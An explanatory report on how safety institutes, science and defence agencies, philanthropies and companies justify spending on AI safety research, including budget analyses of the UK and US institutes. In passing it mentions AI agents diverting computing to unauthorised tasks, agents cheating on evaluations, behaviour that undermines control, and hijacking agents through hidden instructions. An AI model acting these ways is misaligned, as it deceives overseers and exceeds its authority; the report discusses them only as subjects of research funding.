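# How governments, foundations and AI companies justify what they spend on AI safety research

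## What does it mean to justify spending on AI safety research?

AI safety research is meant to prevent or reduce serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, failure or loss of human control. It ranges from experiments on how a model arrives at its answers to studies of how a power grid would cope with a cyberattack that AI helped to plan. Government safety institutes, science and defence agencies, philanthropies and AI companies pay for it. A funder's stated rationale consists of the reasons it publishes for its choice of research.

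To justify spending on AI safety research, a funder has to show more than that AI could do great harm. It also has to address whether the money might do more good if spent on something else, such as security measures, regulation or hospital beds. A company might do the research anyway because it wants the results for itself, or another funder might be better placed to pay, so the funder has to address those possibilities too.

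### What each kind of funder brings besides money

Government safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, once the US AI Safety Institute, is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Besides money, an institute has a close connection to legal authority. It may have no power of its own to compel a company, but companies that receive its requests know it belongs to a state that can pass laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that government agencies can also bring the leading developers together and induce them to offer early or discounted access to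 models.

Science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation justify their grants by peer review, in which outside specialists judge whether a proposal's methods could answer its question. Defence agencies more often start from a technical goal and look for teams to reach it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), for example, funds a project to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, which would remove a whole class of security flaws.

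A foundation doesn't answer to voters or shareholders, so it can fund an unproven researcher or an odd idea and accept the loss if the work produces nothing.

According to Bengio and colleagues, leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, and outsiders cannot afford to build their own because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders who want to study the strongest models therefore need a company's permission.

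Some funders fit more than one of these categories. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that makes grants like other philanthropies, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

### Threat models

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. This can include harms that have no attacker, but the term comes from computer security, and many people still use it only for attacks. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes threat models as ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI.

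The route matters most to a funder because research could help at each step, so two funders who fear the same attack could support entirely different work. A novice who wants to make a dangerous pathogen might download a model whose developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), retrain it to remove its safeguards, ask it for laboratory instructions, and order synthetic DNA. Casper and Mindermann list research that bears on nearly every step: filters that keep weapons-relevant text out of the training data, methods for removing dangerous knowledge so that retraining cannot easily restore it, "uplift studies" that measure how much a model adds to a novice's abilities, and better screening of DNA orders.

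Most of what funders worry about fits into four families of threat model.

| Family | What goes wrong | Category in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development | Malicious use |
| Misalignment and loss of control | An AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend; at worst, people can no longer reliably correct or stop it | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
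| Unreliability of deployed systems | A system in ordinary use invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice | Malfunctions (reliability challenges) |
| Societal harm | Wide use of AI does damage that no single attacker or failure explains, such as lost jobs or concentrated power | Systemic risks |

The categories used here are close to those in the *International AI Safety Report*, but that report has three and groups unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions. It makes sense to separate them in a study of funding because a company has a commercial reason to fix wrong answers, which lose it customers, but a much weaker reason to study a loss of control that has not happened.

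The families also overlap more than a table suggests. Bengio and colleagues define a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control what happens. This could belong to the second family or the fourth. The 2026 edition dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which some funders would call societal harms. "Systemic risk" also has a different meaning in the European Union's AI Act, where it refers to risks of large-scale harm from AI models, so a grant "on systemic risk" may concern job losses or bioweapons.

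A funder's ranking of dangers from 2024 may also be out of date. The report, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

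The economic argument for funding AI safety research is that safety knowledge is a public good, which markets undersupply. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard test. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. An oil reserve is both. Ocean fish are only rivalrous, because it is hard to stop people from catching them. A satellite network is only excludable, because its operator can refuse service but an extra user takes nothing from the rest. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither. A published method for catching deception in AI models comes close, since any number of laboratories can use it at once and it makes even people who paid nothing towards it safer.

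Suppose such a method would cost $3 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $1 million. Together they would be $7 million better off. But no developer will spend $3 million to save $1 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Economists call this free-riding. The problem is worse when most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-made intimate images, where the developer doesn't pay for the harm to victims.

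The argument has limits, several of which Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge. Knowledge may be free to share, but the computing power, money and skilled people that produce it are scarce. Safety work is often hard to separate from work on capabilities, so a state or company may want to keep a safety technique to itself for the advantage it brings. The case is also strongest for published research, because a company that studies its own model and keeps the results secret has not supplied a public good, however careful the study.

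*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that how badly markets undersupply safety depends on the danger. Competition already pushes firms to work on reliability, because a firm that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers from its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such dependable advantage. Exploratory safety research also has high upfront costs, and its results spill over to rivals, which is the usual justification for public research grants. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey records researchers' preferences and doesn't establish what level of spending would be efficient. Some caution is also warranted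 because Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes mandatory insurance as part of the remedy.

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 reach somewhat different conclusions about how far market incentives promote AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to other firms, lowering their production costs but exposing them to accidents. The supplier gains from investing in safety even when accidents don't harm its own reputation, which counts against the view that markets provide no safety at all. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose AI agent diverts some of its computing capacity to an unauthorised task. As the agent diverts more, useful AI services grow scarcer and each remaining unit earns more profit. If the agent values the firm's revenue, for example because revenue pays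 for its computing, that rising profit discourages further diversion. But the prospect of a common loss helps to sustain diversion, because it lowers the reward the agent can expect from useful work. The paper also finds that when diversion harms other firms, the investors who pay for AI capacity may not bear all of the losses, so a government might do some good by curbing that investment.

Neither paper measures actual spending, but together they suggest that the size of the gap depends on who suffers the loss. The market closes part of the gap when customers suffer the loss, which leaves less for governments and foundations to pay for than when strangers suffer it.

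### Security, competitiveness and scientific merit

Governments can justify spending on AI safety research as national security without arguing that the market has failed. States already defend their citizens against attack, and AI changes the attacks they face. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A large state may gain so much from its own protection that it will pay for it regardless of what others do. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for such actors, and the rest of the world can benefit from what they buy. But security is also a reason to keep research secret, and classified results do little for people who can't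 see them.

The argument from economic competitiveness is that growth depends on safety. Casper and Mindermann argue that doubts about reliability and security are leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), so research that settles those doubts both helps business and protects people. This case is easy to make to a finance ministry, but it is also the most vulnerable to Trout's point, because firms already have reason to spend their own money on reliability. The argument is stronger when applied to the industry's shared reputation, which no single firm has enough reason to protect. Trout notes that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, public and regulatory backlash hurt the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong.

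An agency can justify funding AI safety research on its scientific merit without forecasting a disaster. Bengio and colleagues observe that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads a model to a given output, and that nobody can yet offer the kind of numerical assurance that mature safety-critical industries have to provide. These are good open questions whether or not a disaster is coming. The weakness of this justification is that it helps an agency choose between two AI safety proposals but not between AI safety and astronomy.

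### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Philanthropies that compare very different causes often use a test built for that purpose. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form the next year. It has three factors. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem, tractability is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase that an extra dollar buys. As ratios:

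(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios gives marginal value, the good done by spending the next dollar. "% of problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third in the same way.

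As an invented example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem would avert $50 million of expected damage, and that a 1% rise in spending would solve 0.02% of it. If the field now spends $10 million a year, a 1% rise costs $100,000 and averts $1 million of damage, or $10 for each dollar spent. If the field already spends $100 million a year and everything else is the same, a 1% rise costs $1 million and averts only $1 of damage for each dollar spent.

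Neglectedness is then the inverse of current spending. This works well if returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of money solves the same further share of the problem, because tractability then stays constant as spending grows and neglectedness falls. Pablo (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder for the point that separating tractability from neglectedness makes less sense when returns are linear. In that case they would merge the two into one factor, "leverage", the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. The ratios also can't be calculated for a problem on which nobody has spent anything, since a percentage increase from zero has no meaning, which is a drawback in a test meant to find neglected problems.

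The tractability term is easy to abuse. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers someone who accepts that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but thinks B is 100 times more tractable. That person would give B a third as much as A. Causes often differ 300-fold in size, but a 100-fold difference in tractability is a much bolder claim, which requires either very unusual returns or the absence of any workable plan for A. For AI safety, the least certain estimate is probably importance. A funder can count fraud cases, but has to estimate the expected damage from a loss of control using forecasts, laboratory studies and theory.

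### Five questions for any rationale

Funders mix these arguments freely, and a press release may run through three of them in a paragraph. Five questions help to pull a rationale apart:

1. What harm does the funder name, and in which threat family?
2. What gap does it claim, that is, why would the work not happen anyway?
3. What is the theory of change, the steps by which the grant is supposed to reduce the harm?
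4. Why should this funder pay, and not another?
5. Over what time horizon should the benefit arrive?

A foundation might give a university team $400,000 over two years to test whether retraining a model with public weights restores dangerous biological knowledge that its developer had removed.

The harm is misuse by the novice with the downloaded model. The claimed gap is that a developer gains little from publishing proof that its own safeguard fails. In the theory of change, the team publishes a test, developers adopt it and hold back or repair the models that fail, and fewer attackers get useful help. The weak step is adoption, because nothing obliges a developer to run the test. That bears on the fourth question. A foundation can tolerate a null result and has no product to protect, but a government institute would have a better chance of getting the test into use, so the foundation should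 probably partner with one from the start. The main problem is the two-year time horizon. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so models well beyond today's best could be free to download before the team reports. The same grant might be worth more if it were paid out over nine months for a rougher test.

### Why totals for the field mislead

Nobody has a reliable figure for what the world spends on AI safety research, and the figures in circulation often measure different things.

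Funding commitments can differ greatly from what is spent in a given year. Bengio and colleagues record a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. They also call known spending on resilience small compared with private investment in generative AI, which came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The pledge equals nearly three quarters of that sum, but both statements can be true because a pledge can take years to pay out and this one also covers other causes. Adding the full pledge to one year's total would therefore overstate spending on resilience. The same problem arises with smaller awards, such as AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems, which came to "up to" £4 million. That figure is a maximum, so actual spending may be lower.

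Regranting makes the same money appear twice in lists of grants. If a foundation gives $5 million to a fund and the fund passes it on to researchers, the two organisations' grants add up to $10 million, though researchers received $5 million. This happens regularly among AI safety philanthropies, several of which support one another's funds.

Companies often give computing power or model access instead of cash. A company can value such a gift at its list price even if supplying it cost far less, and the researchers might have bought something else if given cash.

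Company research is the largest gap in estimates of safety spending. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary and an allowance for overheads. If a team might have between 5 and 20 members, the headcount alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. Full disclosure would not settle the figure either because, as Trout observes, safety investment is hard to separate from investment in a better product. For example, an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more faithfully contributes to both.

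Definitions of "safety" also differ. Casper and Mindermann confine their agenda to technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out policy research and self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues include public education about AI among efforts to build resilience, along with Anthropic's $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. A grant to study job losses therefore counts as safety spending under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

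These errors also affect the test that many philanthropies use, which treats neglectedness as the inverse of current spending. Two analysts whose spending totals differ fivefold will therefore differ fivefold on the value of the next dollar, even if they agree about everything else.

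## Why do government safety institutes pay for research?

Government safety institutes pay for research because ministers and officials need to know what advanced AI systems can do, and would otherwise have to take the developers' word for it. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI share this reason, but they disagree about which dangers they should cover. By November 2026 they also differed widely in how much money they had and how much of their work they made public.

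### What AISI is trying to find out

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff monitor AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and work on remedies, including safeguards, alignment and control. Safeguards stop a model from giving users dangerous help. Alignment research tries to make models act as intended, and control research looks for ways to limit the damage if they don't.

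The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worries about both misuse and misalignment, and so do ministers. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release that the Cabinet Office issued with AISI on 12 October, covers both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control.

AISI says less about why the work wouldn't happen without government money. The best answer is probably that governments lack information. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that in the United States companies keep much of what they know about their best models secret from competitors, and that policymakers get only infrequent, sanitised briefings. There is no obvious reason why Britain would be different. A government therefore has grounds to pay even for a test that a developer has already run, because officials want the result from someone with no product to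 sell.

AISI is meant to make AI safer by getting early access to a model, testing it, and passing its findings to the developer, who may repair the model, and to ministers, who may act. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes AISI as testing the most powerful models before release, and the Cabinet Office said in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation after work with developers and the US government. The last step is the weak one. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only a request. The government is considering stronger law, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but until Parliament passes it, a company can disregard AISI's findings.

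The findings can be useful even without compulsion. AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards for closed models, because in cybersecurity those safeguards may provide less than half a year of protection before a similar capability is free to download. It also suggests that an evaluation becomes outdated within months. The institute's work on alignment and control is longer-term, since much of it concerns systems more capable than today's.

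### From "safety" to "security"

The UK government renamed the institute in February 2025. Its announcement linked the new name to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said security had been its focus from the start.

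AISI's later work mostly supports what Hogarth said. Its research aims still include alignment and control, which sound more like "safety" than "security". Its researchers have also published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, a subject that a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. The change probably matters most to researchers outside the institute. A team studying whether AI discriminates in lending decisions, for example, would now struggle to present its work as part of AISI's mission, though ministers set the mission's scope and could change it again.

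### AISI's budget and grants

An Associated Press story of 8 November 2026, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for AISI.

HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, as part of a larger package on AI. The money has been committed, not spent, and the announcement gives no period for it. If AISI now costs about £60 million a year, £120 million would double its budget for two years, raise it by half for four years, or by a fifth for ten years.

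The Treasury justifies the money as a contribution to economic growth, while AISI describes its own mission as informing governments. The Treasury says that Britain should stay at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, and that AISI should test new systems and develop technical standards. It argues that the economic benefits of AI depend on resilience to new threats, and that resilience gives investors the confidence to build in Britain. The two justifications are compatible, but they could conflict if AISI found something that frightened investors.

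AISI also funds outside research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. Applicants have to show a clear path to impact and propose research that would not otherwise happen. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks reworking their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute. The institute aims to decide within four weeks of receiving the full application, and the process takes about three months from first form to first meeting.

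The research sponsors are the scheme's main attraction, because a university team gets advice from people who test unreleased models, and its results may feed into those tests. They are also its main limitation, because a team that designs its study with AISI staff is less likely to study something AISI considers unimportant, or to ask whether AISI's own methods work. The payment terms also favour established institutions. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, so a small nonprofit may have to find money for the first salaries elsewhere.

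The institute's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on how AI failures could disrupt financial markets, healthcare, energy grids and other systems that society depends on. The scheme was capped at £4 million, so the average award was at most £200,000. The full £4 million would be about a fifteenth of a £60 million annual budget. Apart from the Alignment Project, a separate pooled fund that AISI leads, the institute's grant schemes are small compared with what it spends on its own staff and computing.

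### The American centre's three names

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, according to IFP, shifted its mandate towards national security risks and foreign developments. The following month the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave the centre seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

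The name changed again after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that some agencies were still using "AI", and noted that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. CAISSI has no special responsibility for that kind of system. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors (Gates and Szakal, 2026), described the centre's job as leading testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current mandate uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2026 renaming therefore seems to have changed only the vocabulary, unlike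 the 2025 renaming, which came with a change in the centre's job.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out that mandate. The centre must evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess adversaries' AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control of a system or change its behaviour). It helps industry write voluntary standards, represents the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works to ensure American dominance of international standards.

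Only some of these reasons concern safety. A backdoor in a Chinese model that runs an American power company's software could do serious harm. If another country's standards prevail, American companies lose business, but nobody is necessarily less safe. The budget request includes both kinds of reason. Gates and Szakal first justify more money for the centre as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and then turn to testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

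The word "demonstrable" also limits the research. This limit is sensible for a small body that has to persuade sceptical officials, because a test can show whether a model finds software flaws or helps to design a toxin. But researchers have to study a danger before they can demonstrate it, and a funder that waits for the demonstration leaves that early work to others. The mandate doesn't mention loss of control, but the words "such as" leave room for it. The case for including it grew during 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The centre already does some relevant work, including research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

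NIST gave a fuller list of research areas in December 2025. CAISI staff were testing how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, and checking whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are statistically valid. Other projects measured foreign political bias in models and how much AI raises productivity across a range of tasks. NIST calls the productivity studies "uplift studies", a term biosecurity researchers also use for their tests on novices, so someone counting grants by keyword could easily confuse the two.

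The centre bases its claim to be the right funder on its connections. It is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, and it works with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Its time horizon is short, which fits its job of evaluating models around the time of their release.

### Ten million dollars or eighty-four million?

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $84 million because they measure different things.

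| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | IFP; ABC News |
| $11 million | The base from which NIST calculates its 2027 request | Gates and Szakal; IFP |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | IFP |
| $26 million | Estimated yearly cost of a "limited" centre | IFP |
| $27 million or $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | IFP ($27 million); Gates and Szakal ($28 million) |
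| $84 million | Estimated yearly cost of an "equipped" centre | IFP |

The $15 million figure combines the centre's $10 million appropriation for fiscal year 2026 with half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The total is a fair estimate of what the centre could spend in 2026, but the appropriation alone is a better guide to what it can count on. IFP acknowledges that the loan predates the AI Action Plan and was for a narrower purpose.

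To reach $84 million, IFP translated the centre's official tasks into jobs and grouped them into four areas of work:

- bringing AI expertise into government ($3.5 million)
- developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million)
- monitoring AI and running the evaluations ($13.7 million)
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry ($10.2 million)

These add up to $52 million. IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, so $52 million would pay for nearly 150 people. It then adds leaders and support staff, plus 10% for other overheads. To that subtotal it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Since the final total is $84 million, these percentages imply about $65 million for staff, including about $13 million for leaders and support staff. At the same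 cost per employee, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if the centre spent nothing on computing.

The estimate is a reasonable price for the tasks, but it has weaknesses. IFP says the centre needs "at least" $84 million in its summary but "up to" $84 million in its appendix. It checked its numbers against staffing at AISI and similar organisations, so the total's closeness to AISI's budget doesn't independently confirm it. IFP also says the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press comparison. If AISI costs about $80 million, the $850 million figure would be right only if the federal budget were more than ten times Britain's, and the federal budget is closer to four times Britain's.

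IFP's limited centre would cost $26 million and run core tests on new American and foreign models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and for backdoors. Another $58 million, for a total of $84 million, would pay for more frequent and thorough testing, help in steering intelligence collection, a system for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, and a larger American presence in standards bodies. Some of these additions are valuable, but the first $26 million probably does more for safety per dollar. The administration's 2027 request would pay for roughly the limited version.

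IFP argues for more spending mainly because new AI abilities can catch the government unprepared. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better at hacking than earlier models, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. A bigger centre might have given earlier warning, though it would not necessarily have got another agency access to the model.

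IFP also campaigns on the subject, and signed an April 2026 letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 24 other organisations asked congressional appropriators for more money for NIST. According to the letter, Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, so the centre's $10 million was less than a fifth of that.

The administration's request does show that it values the centre more than much of NIST's other work. According to Gates and Szakal, the request would raise the centre's budget by $17 million while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. But Congress has to appropriate the money. It was still working on the 2027 budget in June, and in November, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

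IFP also suggests raising money through a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress would have to create and that would let companies and philanthropies support the agency's work. Under IFP's proposal, the foundation would support fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations would still pay for core work. But companies could then help pay the staff of the centre that tests their models.

### Who decides what the centre publishes?

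In early June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. According to the explanation summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026), the pause would last while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI, and it came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

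The centre published at least one report afterwards, an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. That would fit a policy of continuing to publish on foreign models while saying less about American ones, though one case can't establish this. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

The administration has also been secretive about its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, which it completed in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not yet released it. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. But it later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses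 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to let the government test, so they can't judge what it means for a model to have been tested under it.

The centre's leadership was unsettled throughout. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press anonymously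 that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the move think the centre will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it is closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders nearer to decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, because an accurate evaluation is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers after they have made up their minds.

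Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Altered findings are so far only a fear, but most publication has already stopped. The risk that a report would teach attackers how to misuse a model can justify removing the dangerous details, and perhaps delaying the report, but it is a weak reason to withhold nearly everything. Withholding that much also undermines the public-good argument for government funding.

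More influence would be some compensation if the White House acted on the findings, but the public has little way to check whether it does. The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November.

AISI is not independent of politicians. It is part of a ministry, and the government changed its remit in 2025. But it continues to publish, so outsiders can see what it studies and dispute its results. That probably matters more for research quality than an institute's formal position in government.

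### Institutes in other countries

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, almost as much as the US gives CAISSI, though Canada is a much smaller country. The institute divides its research between CIFAR, a research organisation that supports projects proposed by academics, and the National Research Council, which works on projects the government chooses. Singapore made an existing university centre its safety institute in 2024 and justified this as a way to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. These and other institutes work together through an international network.

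The European Union's AI Office is part of a regulator, so it has a different reason to pay for research. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. It therefore needs tests it can defend in a legal dispute. AISI and CAISSI can work with rougher methods, but they depend on access that companies choose to give.

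### Which tasks need a state?

Some tasks, such as imposing and easing export controls, need a government rather than a foundation. In June 2026 the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Two weeks later Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed access to Mythos (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). A government that makes such decisions needs people it trusts to tell it whether the safeguards work, which is a strong argument for employing some technical staff of its own.

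Another good reason for governments to fund this research is that they hold classified knowledge. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that secret. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with departments that have the expertise, and to use intelligence on how other countries deploy AI. But this reason applies to less of the work than it might seem, because CAISSI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations.

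Early access to models is a harder case because developers give it to AISI and CAISSI voluntarily, so it doesn't strictly require official power. Companies may still trust a government more than a private group to protect their secrets. A government also adds some independence from the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since AISI also tests models, but the complaint is fair for much of the industry. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. If it worked, evaluators would not have to depend on the companies they assess, and an official who disliked one evaluator's results would find it harder to silence the rest.

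Official status matters little for much of the remaining research. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, and a university could have run AISI's persuasion experiments. IFP expects outsiders to do much of the work on detecting backdoors and resisting attacks, and it assigns few staff to general capability tests because industry already does them well. AISI also relies on outside researchers, paying universities and nonprofits through the Challenge Fund. A state may still be right to pay for this research as a public good, but it doesn't have to employ the researchers. The United States now has a good reason to place some of them outside government, where the White House cannot stop them from publishing.

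## Why do science and defence agencies pay for it?

A university team seeking public money for AI safety research can also apply to a science council, a defence agency or an advanced research agency, though none of them exists to make AI safe. A science council, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), exists to produce discoveries and trained researchers. A defence agency wants equipment that works in combat. An advanced research agency, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), spends large sums on technical ideas that may fail. Each has had to explain how AI safety serves its existing purpose, and that explanation affects which projects it funds.

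### AI Forge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, so the programme has to serve both a military and a scientific purpose. The two agencies launched it with CAISSI on 1 June 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme in July 2025.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research agenda, argues that private industry underfunds research that military AI needs. Military AI may have to act in life-or-death situations, faster than people can supervise it, while connecting securely to old equipment and meeting strict certification rules. Solving these problems brings no immediate commercial payoff, so companies concentrate on other things.

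The agenda has three research areas:

- Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, so that people can oversee it.
- Control research, as DARPA uses the term, tries to make AI systems carry out what people intend, and to contain or correct them when they don't. This includes much of what other funders call alignment.
- Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly while someone attacks it.

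Each area has five challenges, making fifteen in all. DARPA plans to revise them every six months because the field changes quickly. A project can last a year, so the list may change twice before a team finishes.

The claim of neglect fits some of the challenges better than others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work at several levels of military classification without leaking secrets between them. But banks also want agents that resist manipulation, and the security incidents of 2026 gave the leading developers their own reasons to improve containment. DARPA hopes that companies will later invest in the research, which it expects to speed up industry's adoption of AI. The claim is probably best understood as a claim about timing. Companies may eventually pay for much of this work, but not while it is at too early a stage or too specific to military needs to sell.

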